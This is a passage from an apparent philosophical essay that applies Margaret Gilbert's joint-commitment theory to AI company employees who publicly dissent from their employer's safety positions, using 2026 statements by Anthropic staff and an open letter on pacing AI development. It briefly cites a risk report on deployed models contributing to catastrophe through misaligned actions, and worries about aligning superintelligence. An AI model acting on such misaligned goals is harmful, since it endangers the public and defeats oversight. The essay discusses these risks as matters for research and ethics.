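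Lefkowitz accepts the observation but rejects the conclusion. He imagines another robber, Fran, who also robbed Jack but didn't extract a promise from him. If Jack called the police, a rebuke from Fran would sound bizarre, and one from Carol less so. Lefkowitz thinks this shows only that the promise makes Carol's complaint intelligible, not that Jack has any reason not to call. In his view, Jack wouldn't be irrational if he called just because he felt like it. For Lefkowitz, a joint commitment is like a law, which exists whether or not people have sufficient reason to obey it. He also finds it odd to call something a genuine reason if moral reasons always override it.

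Lefkowitz seems right about Jack. The researcher's case is less clear, because a bonus puts less pressure on someone than a gun does. If the researcher later contradicts the sentence, the manager can say "you told us you were comfortable with it", and everyone will understand the complaint. How much weight it deserves depends on what the researcher risked by objecting. A researcher who had just watched a colleague lose their job for objecting has a good excuse for going along, but one who only wanted to avoid an awkward minute does not.

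Unlike Jack, who at least said the words, people who say nothing out of fear may not have expressed readiness at all. If everyone knows that staff keep quiet because they are afraid, nobody can reasonably take their silence as joining in the view.

### What experiments show about everyday obligations

Gilbert defends her theory largely by appealing to how people already understand acting together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) aims to explain features of acting together "as this is ordinarily understood", including that the parties have obligations to one another and that each needs the others' concurrence to leave early. Several experiments have tested whether ordinary people understand acting together this way. The experiments involve walks and robberies, so they bear on company positions only indirectly, by testing the idea of joint commitment that Gilbert also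 uses to explain collective belief.

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, ran three preregistered online experiments, two of them based on Gilbert's story about Ned and Olive's walk up a hill. In the first, 92 people each read one of three versions. In one, the pair have planned to hike to the top and have set off. In another, each has secretly decided to stop halfway. In the last, they are hiking separately and happen to meet. Every version ends with Olive telling a friend, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants rated on a five-point scale whether this was accurate and whether the pair had a commitment, and an obligation, to walk to the top. In the second experiment, another 91 people read the same stories, except that Olive said "We will walk to the top of the hill." The average ratings were:

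| | Plan intact | Both secretly gave up | Hiking separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive's statement is accurate (first experiment) | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| They have a commitment (first experiment) | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Olive's statement is accurate (second experiment) | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| They have a commitment (second experiment) | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

On Gilbert's theory, neither hiker can cancel the plan alone, so a pair who have both secretly given up should get about the same ratings as a pair whose plan is intact. The pair who had given up got much lower ratings, no higher than those for two people who never had a joint plan. Ratings of obligation, however, did not differ significantly between the versions. Michael and Butterfill suggest that people may have found "obligation" too strong a word for a casual hike.

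Gilbert's theory did somewhat better in the third experiment, in which 63 people read about a tennis match. Roz and Dan have decided to play five sets, and in one version each secretly decides to stop after two. Participants' average agreement with the statement "We are playing a 5-set match" was 3.47 in that version and 3.88 when the plan was intact, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they rated the players' commitment lower in the version where they secretly decided to stop (2.83 against 3.70).

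Michael and Butterfill think it's too early to reject Gilbert's theory. Both partners had given up in these stories, so one partner may still be unable to cancel a plan alone. But the results matter more for Gilbert than they would for many philosophers, because she holds that people who share an intention understand that they have these obligations.

Other experiments have found that people do see obligations in acting together. *Normativity in joint action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, 2019) reports six studies, each with 101 to 171 American adults. In two of them, a pair walks down Fifth Avenue for six blocks until one person leaves. Participants saw more of an obligation to tell the other person about leaving when the two had been chatting than when they had only walked side by side. They also saw more of a right to call out the person who left, but this effect was weaker, with the median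 rating rising only from 0 to 1 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In a scenario from another study, two men are breaking into a cash machine when the one holding the bag suddenly walks off. The median rating of his obligation to tell his partner was 5, compared with 0 when the two were strangers taking cash from a malfunctioning machine. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar argue that ordinary morality can't easily explain this result, since it would require the robber to stop as soon as possible.

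Gilbert's theory requires people who leave a joint activity to get the others' agreement, which is much more demanding than telling them. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021), in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, asked 214 people whether a person leaving had to seek permission. The median answer was 0 when the two had just been chatting, the same as for strangers, and 3 when they had exchanged promises. In a follow-up with 192 people, the median rating was 5 for an obligation to notify the other person and 1 for an obligation to seek permission. They conclude that the need for permission comes from promising, not from acting together.

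The philosopher Guido Löhr objected that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar had worded their two questions differently, asking whether the walker "should" notify the other person but whether the walker would "have to" seek permission. In *Response to Löhr* (2023), they put the permission question to 101 new participants using "should", and the answers did not differ significantly from the earlier ones. They describe the everyday view as "normativist but not Gilbertian", meaning that people see obligations as part of acting together but not the ones Gilbert describes.

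A later experiment gave Gilbert more support. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2024), in *Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, had 326 people read either about the robbers or about people returning a faulty machine's cash to the bank. The median rating of the need for permission was 2 for robbers acting together and 3 for robbers who had also exchanged promises, which was not a significant difference. For people returning the money together, the median was 0.5. Participants also thought the robbers had stronger obligations to notify, perhaps because being left behind during a robbery has worse consequences.

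These intuitions may also vary between countries. In *The Sense of Commitment in Joint Action*, Michael, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) found that participants in India were far more likely than those in the UK to think there was an obligation to persist in helping.

If the usual obligation is to give notice, even an employee who is a party to the company's position could meet that obligation by telling colleagues that they no longer stand behind the position. An internal memo would be enough. Employees who had promised to stand behind the position would probably also need their colleagues' agreement.

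### An executive, a researcher and an engineer

Suppose three employees each tell a reporter, without qualification, that the company's methods will not keep pace. One is an executive who helped draft the official sentence, one is a safety researcher who objected to it internally, and one is an engineer who has never read it.

The executive is clearly a party because they helped draft the position and approved its wording, even if they privately doubted it at the time. The other drafters would have grounds to complain even if the executive was right to speak.

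Whether the researcher is a party depends on what happened after the objection. If the drafters read the researcher's memo and published the sentence anyway, the researcher never expressed readiness, and the memo is good evidence of the opposite. If the researcher took part in a group vote and lost, the researcher is probably a party, because Gilbert allows groups to form beliefs by simple majority vote. The case is harder to decide if the researcher said "I still disagree, but let's go with it." That might mean the researcher will let the sentence stand as everyone's view, as when Roz went along with Mark about war, or only that the researcher won't obstruct its publication, much as Jeff Bezos backed a series he doubted would be any good.

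Heim thinks whistleblowers who want to remain in their group risk an especially sharp rebuke, because they seem to claim that they can be members in good standing while keeping only some of its commitments. A researcher who voted on the company's position and then denied it in a newspaper might deserve that rebuke. One who never committed to the position could reply that they had kept every commitment they made.

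The engineer could be a party only through an authorising commitment. Gilbert's theory allows people to be committed to views they have never heard of, so the engineer could be a party without having read the sentence. But colleagues who wanted to complain would have to point to something the engineer did that let the company's leaders decide what they would all believe, and working there is not enough. The engineer may well have been careless, since they know little about the safety methods and the reporter might mistake the remark for inside knowledge. If so, the reporter's readers have a complaint, but the engineer's colleagues don't.

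## Whether saying "personally, I disagree" is enough

The executive, the researcher and the engineer all flatly denied the company's sentence. Suppose instead that the researcher is a party to the position and tells the reporter, "Personally, I doubt that our methods will keep pace." On Gilbert's theory, colleagues have no grounds for complaint, because being a party to a position doesn't oblige anyone to hide a contrary opinion.

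### What the duty forbids

The duty only forbids members from contradicting the group's view without a disclaimer, and according to Gilbert and Pilchman, it applies only when members are speaking as parties to the joint commitment. At other times they may be free to contradict that view outright.

Gilbert and Pilchman don't list the relevant contexts. These presumably include an interview arranged by the press office but not dinner with a friend. A research conference is harder to classify, since the speaker's badge shows the company's name but the audience expects to hear what the speaker found. A researcher who is unsure can add the disclaimer.

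On Gilbert's account, as Townsend describes it, nobody has to pretend to believe the group's view, but each party does have a duty to declare it "when appropriate". An employee presenting the company's safety plans to a customer might therefore have to state the official position, and saying nothing might breach the duty. They could state it honestly by saying, "The company's position is that our methods will keep pace. I'm less confident." Because this duty allows public disagreement and sometimes requires people to speak, it is not a general duty of public silence.

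This may seem too lenient. Jointly committed people are supposed to emulate a single believer, and someone who believed that the methods would keep pace wouldn't say "personally, I doubt it". Gilbert could reply that a speaker who says "personally" briefly steps out of the shared role and lets the listener know that the group holds a different view.

That reply won't reassure an employer. If 180 of a company's 200 safety researchers publicly said they personally doubted the sentence, all 180 would have kept their commitment, but hardly anyone outside the company would still believe the sentence.

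The disclaimer covers only speech, so a researcher who has publicly disagreed still owes colleagues whatever work the collective belief requires. It also doesn't change the group's view. To change that view, members can question it among themselves. Townsend quotes Gilbert's example of three allied states that believe, as an alliance, that bombing a certain country will achieve their goal. Each now wants the bombing to stop, for its own reasons. Karl, who represents one of them, asks whether bombing will really work. Peter says it could just as easily have the opposite effect, the others agree, and the alliance has a new belief without anyone having broken with the old one. A researcher who asks colleagues whether the methods will really keep pace is doing what Karl did.

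### When the company only plans by the position

A company may treat "our methods will keep pace" as a working assumption, much as Google DeepMind's safety researchers plan on no large, sudden jumps in capability. Staff then owe one another work based on that assumption, such as designing tests for the next generation of models, but they don't owe anyone a statement that it is true. If the company has labelled it an assumption, a researcher who calls it "probably false" doesn't contradict the company and needs no disclaimer.

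The trouble comes when a company adopts a claim because it is useful and then presents it as a belief. In Townsend's example, a tobacco company does this with the claim that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Townsend compares this to deciding that it would be good to believe your work is going well. You might then intend to acquire the belief, but you don't have it yet. So a chemist at the company who says that smoking causes cancer doesn't contradict anything the company believes, and at most breaks an agreement about how to talk.

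On Gilbert's account, the chemist could keep even that agreement by prefacing the disagreement with "personally". This would satisfy colleagues but help smokers much less, because they need the chemist's evidence.

Gilbert and Pilchman give a more innocent example of a useful belief. Morale in a philosophy department is low, and a professor who has studied athletic teams says the faculty need to believe their department is one of the best in the world. The others agree. An AI company might adopt an optimistic forecast for similar reasons. Staff who went along with it might owe one another some cheerfulness at work, but it would be strange if they also owed it to one another to repeat the forecast to a legislator.

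In some settings, however, accepting a premise rules out a disclaimer. A trial lawyer who sets aside a belief in the client's guilt can't tell the jury, "Personally, I think he did it," because acting on the premise there means persuading people. A company's lobbyist is in a similar position. A safety researcher is more like a scientist testing a hypothesis, who can call it unproven without spoiling the test. Jurors also know that defence lawyers argue for their clients whatever they privately think, but readers of a company's safety statement have had no such warning.

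### Anthropic's position in September 2026

In September 2026 two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, wrote publicly about the danger of human extinction after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest. Whether they contradicted Anthropic depends on what its official position was.

The most formal statement was the August risk report, in which Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, and that Anthropic does not claim it covers every danger. The report assessed the risk as of July 2026, not over the next decade.

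Anthropic had said much less about the long run, apart from admitting in 2023 that it wasn't confident and claiming in April that there was an achievable path, a claim it soon narrowed. A spokesperson replied to Coxon that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

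Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further in 2025, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But he gave that estimate in an interview, and none of the company's own statements above gives a probability of human extinction.

### What Hubinger and Marks said

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Hubinger said Coxon was correct and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

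The 10% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's "low" rating, and wouldn't have done so even without the word "personally". City AM reported that Hubinger stressed the risk from current models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems help to build their own successors. Someone can consistently think that this year's models are fairly safe and that the next ten years are not.

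The "we" is harder to interpret. "Earnestly" suggests that Hubinger meant what people at the company personally think, not a collective belief in Gilbert's sense. Gilbert and Pilchman recognise that "we believe" is sometimes short for "we all believe". If Hubinger meant it that way, a colleague who thinks extinction is impossible could object to Hubinger speaking for them, but that objection would not concern the official position. If Hubinger meant the company, the claim that AI could kill everyone is reasonably consistent with "unprecedented risks".

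Hubinger came closest to contradicting Anthropic in the remark about the missing plan. It had no disclaimer, and "we" clearly meant the company. The remark would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original April sentence if the company had left that sentence in place. But after the correction, Anthropic claimed a path only for known failures in one model, and Hubinger's remark didn't contradict that.

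Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, began by noting that he was writing "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of my employer". According to Marks, AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and senior staff are generally more worried than junior ones. He says they continue because of commercial incentives and because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build it first.

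He also wrote that developers can nudge models towards better behaviour but have nothing that can "robustly align them". Their plan, if they have one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He added that many staff desperately want to slow down.

Little of this contradicts Anthropic either. Its claim about the "strongest safeguards" compares it with competitors, and the best safeguards available may still not be robust. The point about commercial incentives is less flattering, but City AM's account of Anthropic's reply includes no denial.

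Marks's disclaimer is also limited because much of the post is about what other people believe and want. It makes clear that Anthropic didn't authorise the post, but it can't turn claims about colleagues into personal opinions. If senior staff are no more worried than junior ones, Marks is wrong about them whether or not Marks was speaking for Anthropic.

### A letter the employer endorses

Marks mentioned having signed "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July 2026. The signers warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

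The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the GitHub user akrolsmir, includes a copy of the list saved that day, with 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

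OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter after it was published, according to Notebookcheck. In its endorsement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Anthropic said its research from the month before had already shown the need for such tools.

For an Anthropic employee, signing was not dissent, because the letter's request matched what the company had already published. The same was probably true at OpenAI. One of its signers, Jason Wolfe, wrote that OpenAI had said decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes, and that he strongly agreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

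But signers at Google or Meta couldn't learn their own employers' views from those endorsements. Because the companies endorsed the letter only after it was public, some early signers may have thought they were taking a risk, and signing under that belief can take courage even if the employer turns out to agree.

Some signers said more in their comments than the letter did. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and said these dynamics made catastrophe much more likely. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, thought the measures that might keep superhuman AI under human control were not on track to be ready. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". Carroll's view is close to that of the researcher at 25%, and he stated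 it publicly under his own name.

Other signers were less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. A company that endorsed the letter endorsed its common text, not any of these comments.

Under Gilbert's theory, people who signed the letter are more clearly parties to it than to their employers' safety positions. They openly signed a sentence beginning "We request", knowing that others were signing too, and most of them had probably never done anything similar for a company forecast. If one of them later told a senator, without qualification, that nobody needed such tools, the other signers would have grounds to complain.

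### What the anonymous signatures show

Of the 1,134 early signatories, 267, or about 24%, withheld their names. Some may well have feared their current employer, especially at companies that hadn't endorsed the letter. But nearly half of all the signers worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had also signed, so they had little reason to expect punishment for signing. Others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online or to stop a future employer from finding their names. The total doesn't show how common each reason was.

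Comparing companies would help, and the list allows this because it gives each anonymous signer's employer. If people at Anthropic were as likely to withhold their names as people at Meta, fear of the employer would probably explain little of the anonymity.

The anonymous comments also don't seem harsher than the named ones. An anonymous Anthropic employee was terrified that society was unprepared for AI, but Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at the same company, signed a comment calling the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". The OpenAI employee known online as Roon signed with a real name, and the list used the pseudonym because the organisers thought it was cooler, not out of caution.

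Anonymity can make it harder to separate an employee's view from the company's. When a signer is listed as "Anonymous" followed by "Anthropic", the reader learns only where they work.

We also can't infer much from the people who didn't sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. But the count was from the evening of the letter's first day, and Mowshowitz thought the efforts to gather signatures had concentrated on senior people.

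### When a disclaimer fails

AI companies' published rules on staff speech mainly cover confidentiality and who may speak for the company. Google's code of conduct bars staff from revealing confidential information in outside communications, including social media posts, and from appearing to speak for Google without authorisation. Neither that code nor OpenAI's rule against leaks forbids staff from sharing an opinion that they label as personal and that reveals nothing confidential. Such labels are common enough that Mathieu Lariviere of Meta ended a comment on the July letter with one and called it a "Typical Disclaimer".

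A disclaimer makes little sense for a spokesperson. If the person who defended Anthropic's safeguards to City AM had added "personally, I'm not so sure", reporters would have treated the doubt as the story or as a hint from the company. City AM didn't name the spokesperson, so readers wouldn't have known whose personal view it was. An employer can reasonably expect its press officers to leave their own doubts out of its statements. A press officer who thinks a statement is false can ask someone else to make it, or refuse.

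Employees who have signed a safety report have a different problem, because a disclaimer separates them from the group but not from what they signed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. If one of its four authors had told a journalist a week later, "Personally, I think the risk is high," readers would have wondered why that person had signed the report. The author would have had to explain that they had changed their mind, or that the wording was a compromise.

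Anthropic published two reviews with that report, one by Hubinger and another colleague, Daniel Ziegler, and one by the outside evaluation group METR. A signed review lets a doubtful employee publish their disagreement alongside the official conclusion, where readers are much more likely to see it than in a later social media post.

Senior staff have difficulty speaking only for themselves because people reasonably treat their opinions as professional judgements. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. No passenger would dismiss that as a private opinion. Senior staff may also be able to change the official position, so listeners will wonder why they haven't. Under Gilbert's theory, they can still add a disclaimer, but others will more often take them to be speaking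 for the company. This isn't a good reason for them to stay silent, since their opinions are often the best informed.

Audiences can also ignore the disclaimer. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing by Anthropic, weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Newport quoted the words "I personally" but blamed the company in the headline, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Nolan and City AM did better with Marks's disclaimer, which both reported.

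On Gilbert's account, colleagues have no complaint against a speaker who qualified a remark if a careless audience misses the qualification. But speakers who can foresee the misunderstanding should try to prevent it, for example by putting the qualification in the same sentence as the claim. A journalist who quotes "I personally think it is >10%" will probably keep the "personally", but could easily leave out a notice at the top of a long post.

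A disclaimer also doesn't excuse an employee from the company's failures. In an example from Heim, a construction crew builds a shed that collapses in the first rain. When the customer asks for a refund, one worker refuses to return his share of the money, saying that his own work was sound. Heim finds this outrageous, because the crew as a whole owed the customer a complete shed. An employee who says after a disaster, "Personally, I never believed our methods would keep pace," sounds rather like that worker.

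Heim concludes more generally that members shouldn't act as their own agents where the group's commitments are involved. This needn't rule out all personal disclaimers. The worker is trying to get out of a debt after the shed has collapsed, whereas a researcher who says "personally, I put it at 25%" before anything has gone wrong gives the listener a warning in time to use it.

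## Whether danger to the public outweighs what colleagues owe one another

A researcher who says "personally, I doubt it" normally still honors a joint commitment to the company's position, but colleagues can agree to something stricter. Suppose eight people approved the sentence about keeping pace, including the researcher, who went along with it despite giving it a 25% chance of being true. They also agreed not to express even personal doubts to outsiders until legislators had voted on an AI safety bill. A week before the vote, a legislator asks the researcher whether the company's methods will keep pace. An honest answer would break the agreement, even if the researcher began it with "personally".

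In his conditions for whistleblowing, De George weighs harm to the public against loyalty to the company, but here the researcher has to weigh that harm against an agreement with seven particular people.

### How much the obligation weighs

On Gilbert's view, as Lefkowitz explains it, neither inclination nor self-interest can justify breaking a joint commitment, but another obligation can. Tossut (2015), in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, quotes Gilbert as saying that breaking away from a joint action is sometimes rationally required, sometimes only permitted and sometimes neither, but the passage doesn't explain how to tell these cases apart.

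In *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, Andersen and Andersen imagine that Alex and Corinne agree to make lasagne with their friend Brian at his house, and then a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. Alex and Corinne can stay at home. But if the dinner is for 20 children at Brian's daughter's birthday party, they have to try much harder to find a safe way there. Andersen and Andersen think the difference comes from what Alex and Corinne morally owe Brian and the children, and find it unclear how the joint commitment itself could weigh more just because the activity was more important.

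If that is right, an agreement about catastrophic risk is no more binding in itself than an agreement about dinner. Any extra obligation to keep silent has to come from people who rely on that silence, whereas the public's safety depends on whether the agreed position is correct.

Suppose, as before, that falling behind would carry a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The researcher would then put the overall risk at 7.5%. The bill would cut that risk by a fifth, or 1.5 percentage points, and an honest answer would make the bill 1 percentage point more likely to pass. The answer would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.015 of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the answer would save 150 lives on average. A colleague who gives the methods an 80% chance of keeping pace would put the overall risk at 2% and expect the answer to save 40 lives on average.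 Saving either number of lives easily outweighs sparing seven people embarrassment.

The numbers are invented, and the bill might do harm that they don't include. But they show that people can disagree a lot about the danger and still agree that the researcher should answer. The same isn't true of publishing a dangerous file, which might save lives or lead to deaths, depending on whose estimate is right.

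Tossut's argument helps explain how a loyal group could overlook all this. Tossut analyses joint commitment using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two people each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person loses 3 and the other gains 3. People who think as members of the pair look at its combined payoff, which is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does and 0 if only one does, so they cooperate. Tossut concludes that someone thinking this way would never release the other person from the commitment, and that a selfish person would leave without asking. The practice Gilbert describes, of asking permission to leave, would then make no sense for either.

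But these payoffs cover only the two players. If they are researchers keeping quiet together, and their silence leaves the public worse off by 10, neither the individual payoffs nor the pair's total includes that harm. A researcher who cares about it has a good reason to ask for release, and colleagues who also care have a good reason to grant it.

### A right that colleagues shouldn't use

On Gilbert's view, the researcher's seven colleagues may have the standing to demand silence but still be wrong to demand it if the legislator needs the answer to protect the public. In one of Gilbert's examples, Beth and Mary are out walking together when Mary gets ahead. Beth has the standing to rebuke her, but if Mary is so sensitive that a rebuke would make her seriously ill, Beth should find another way to slow her down.

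Andersen and Andersen go further, arguing that in the storm Brian is morally obliged to waive his right to rebuke his friends for staying at home. Alex and Corinne expect him to see this, so they stay at home without asking him. This both breaks the commitment and ends it, because nobody is left for Brian to cook with.

This works well for a storm because everyone can see it. The researcher's colleagues may look at the same papers, put the chance of keeping pace at 80% and see no emergency. Andersen and Andersen expect people in less obvious cases to ask permission or reopen the question together. The researcher has a week, so could reasonably ask the other seven for release. If they refuse, the researcher can still answer the legislator, but can't expect all seven to agree that they shouldn't complain.

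The friends would also have to use a storm-proof vehicle if they had one. Likewise, a researcher who can protect the public without breaking the agreement should do that first. If the eight agreed to let members speak in confidence to a regulator, and the regulator can act in time, the researcher has less reason to speak publicly. Internal channels at AI companies are a poor substitute when the danger comes from what legislators believe.

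### Agreements to do wrong

Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of Jim, who suggests to Jack on a hot, dry day in southern California that they set a fire. Jack agrees. Gilbert treats this as a real joint commitment, so if Jim loses his nerve, Jack is in a position to insist that he carry on. Jim should still refuse, since the likely consequences are terrible. On Gilbert's view, he has an obligation to Jack, but more important considerations override it.

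Lefkowitz thinks there is nothing to override. He discusses another of Gilbert's examples, in which Belle pays Alice for a promise to kill Cass. Gilbert holds that if Alice doesn't kill Cass, Belle can demand compensation, because Belle paid for Alice's future action and now owns it. Lefkowitz replies that people can claim compensation only for what is rightfully theirs, and Cass's death was never rightfully Belle's. Belle could ask for her money back without ever having had a right to the killing.

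A different account of promises gives less weight to the mere fact of agreement. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that a promise strengthens and protects a reason the promiser already had to do something for the other person's sake, and can't create an obligation without such a reason. In their example, Leo is delighted that Karen shares his love of model ships and promises her one of his. Karen then loses interest and sells her collection, but says she still wants Leo's ship to use as kindling, so Leo no longer has to give it to her.

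The eight might have agreed to keep quiet so that their team could finish checking a disputed test without journalists calling. On Riedener and Schwind's account, the researcher's duty would end when the team finished, even if some colleagues wanted the silence to continue to protect the share price. On Gilbert's account, it would last until the agreed date unless all eight agreed to end it sooner.

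On any of these accounts, the researcher may answer the legislator if enough is at stake. The accounts differ over what the researcher owes the other seven afterwards. If Gilbert is right, the seven had a right to the researcher's silence, and the researcher violated it for a good reason. The researcher would then owe them an explanation and perhaps an apology, as someone would after missing a friend's wedding to take a stranger to hospital. If the researcher had no obligation to stay silent, there is nothing to apologise for, though explaining might still be kind.

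The fire case supports Lefkowitz, because nobody would expect Jim to apologise to Jack for refusing to burn down a valley. But the eight probably thought their agreement was harmless, and some of them may have made plans that relied on it. They seem to deserve an explanation, preferably before the researcher's answer appears in a newspaper.

Someone who breaks a promise may also still be bound by part of it. Riedener and Schwind describe Nathan, who promises his children he will quit smoking and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, and he still has to quit. Likewise, if the eight had a good reason for avoiding the press, the researcher who has answered the legislator should still turn down the newspaper interview.

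### When the company has also promised candour

Suppose the company promises in its charter to tell the public honestly about the risks of its systems, and the eight have jointly committed to upholding it. A researcher who knows of a failed safety test then faces the same kind of conflict as Andersen's scientists, who were committed both to a belief and to sharing evidence against it. The researcher can keep the commitment to the charter only by speaking, which would violate the agreement.

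So colleagues can't settle the matter by citing a commitment, since the researcher can cite one too, but that doesn't mean the charter should take priority.

The lasagne example suggests one reason it might. The friends are at Brian's house on a calmer evening when they discover that the meat has gone bad and the shops are shut. They no longer have to make lasagne, but Andersen and Andersen think they are still committed to cooking something together, and Brian could complain if the others just went home. They compare the two commitments to the tiers of a wedding cake. Someone can remove the top tier, making lasagne, and leave the bottom tier, cooking together, but removing the bottom tier also brings down the top.

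Saying publicly that the methods will keep pace is one way of informing people about the risks. If tests show that the claim is wrong, staff can stop standing by it and still be committed to honesty about risk. Without that commitment, the claim would be worth very little to readers.

The argument has limits, even for a company with such a charter. The norm Andersen describes is about sharing evidence with colleagues, so an internal memo would satisfy it. A promise of candour to the public goes further, but the charter might let management decide how to keep it. The 25% estimate also isn't evidence in the way a failed test is. An ordinary engineer is no more obviously a party to the charter than to the company's forecasts, unless the company asked new staff to read and endorse the charter.

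### The blame a silent member bears

Suppose the researcher says nothing, the bill fails, and the methods fall behind, with terrible results. For the sake of argument, Gilbert takes a group to be guilty if it did something horrible without being forced to, and knew or should have known that it was horrible. She argues that a group's guilt doesn't settle whether any particular member is guilty.

In Gilbert's example, the members of a group are jointly committed to letting a man called Rex set its goals, and he leads it into something horrible. Some members voted for Rex knowing he was belligerent. Others voted against him and took every legal step to stop him, and a few didn't know what he had planned. They can all say "we did this", but they aren't equally to blame.

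Gilbert thinks it can make sense for members who did nothing wrong to feel terrible about what their group has done, a feeling she calls "membership guilt". Her essay opens with a letter in which Winston Churchill, aged 22, told his mother that "we are doing a very wicked thing" in firing on rebels in Crete, which shows that people can say "we" about a policy they condemn.

The silent researcher is to blame for more than belonging to the group. Gilbert notes that many people bear some personal guilt when their group does a terrible wrong, for instance because they didn't speak out when they could have, or did all they could "not to know". She expects this guilt to be small compared with the leaders'. The researcher had an important doubt and said nothing about it when someone in a position to act asked directly. A colleague whom nobody asked, and who had already sent management two memos,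 would deserve less blame, and the engineer who never read the sentence would deserve very little.

Silence can also affect what the group knows. Gilbert holds that a group's knowledge depends on what its members are jointly committed to believing. If all eight hid their doubts even from one another, then on her account the company never believed that its methods were failing. It could still be guilty because it should have known, but their silence would be part of the reason it didn't know.

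Gilbert adds in a footnote that a member's protest might not violate the commitments that hold a group together. Even if it does, the protester doesn't necessarily stop being a member. A researcher who speaks out can therefore still think of the company as "us".

### The unilateralist's curse

The researcher could also be wrong about the danger, and so could anyone else at the company who is thinking of speaking out or leaking. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

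When any one of several people can act alone, the person who thinks most highly of the act can make it happen. That person is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Honest mistakes are enough to cause it, even if no one is selfish or biased.

Suppose ten insiders could each leak a document, and the leak would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 65%. For N people who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

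This assumes that everyone who makes the mistake acts on it. If only one in five would risk their career, each person's chance of leaking falls from 10% to 2%:

| Number of insiders | Everyone who misjudges acts | One in five who misjudge act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | over 99% | 64% |

The mistakes also have to be independent. Ten people who trained together and read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always agreed, the chance of a leak would be 10% again.

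The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how hard such judgements are. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

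Bostrom and colleagues propose that when several people could each act alone, each should be less willing to do so. They calculate how much less for people who can't confer, assuming that the true values of possible acts are spread around zero and that each person's estimate contains a random error about as large as that spread. If only one person could act, that person should act on any estimate above zero. If two could, each should require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and if four could, above 1. People who can confer should share their reasons or hold a vote. Those who can't confer can ask themselves how a vote among everyone able to act would go.

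### Pressures that already keep people quiet

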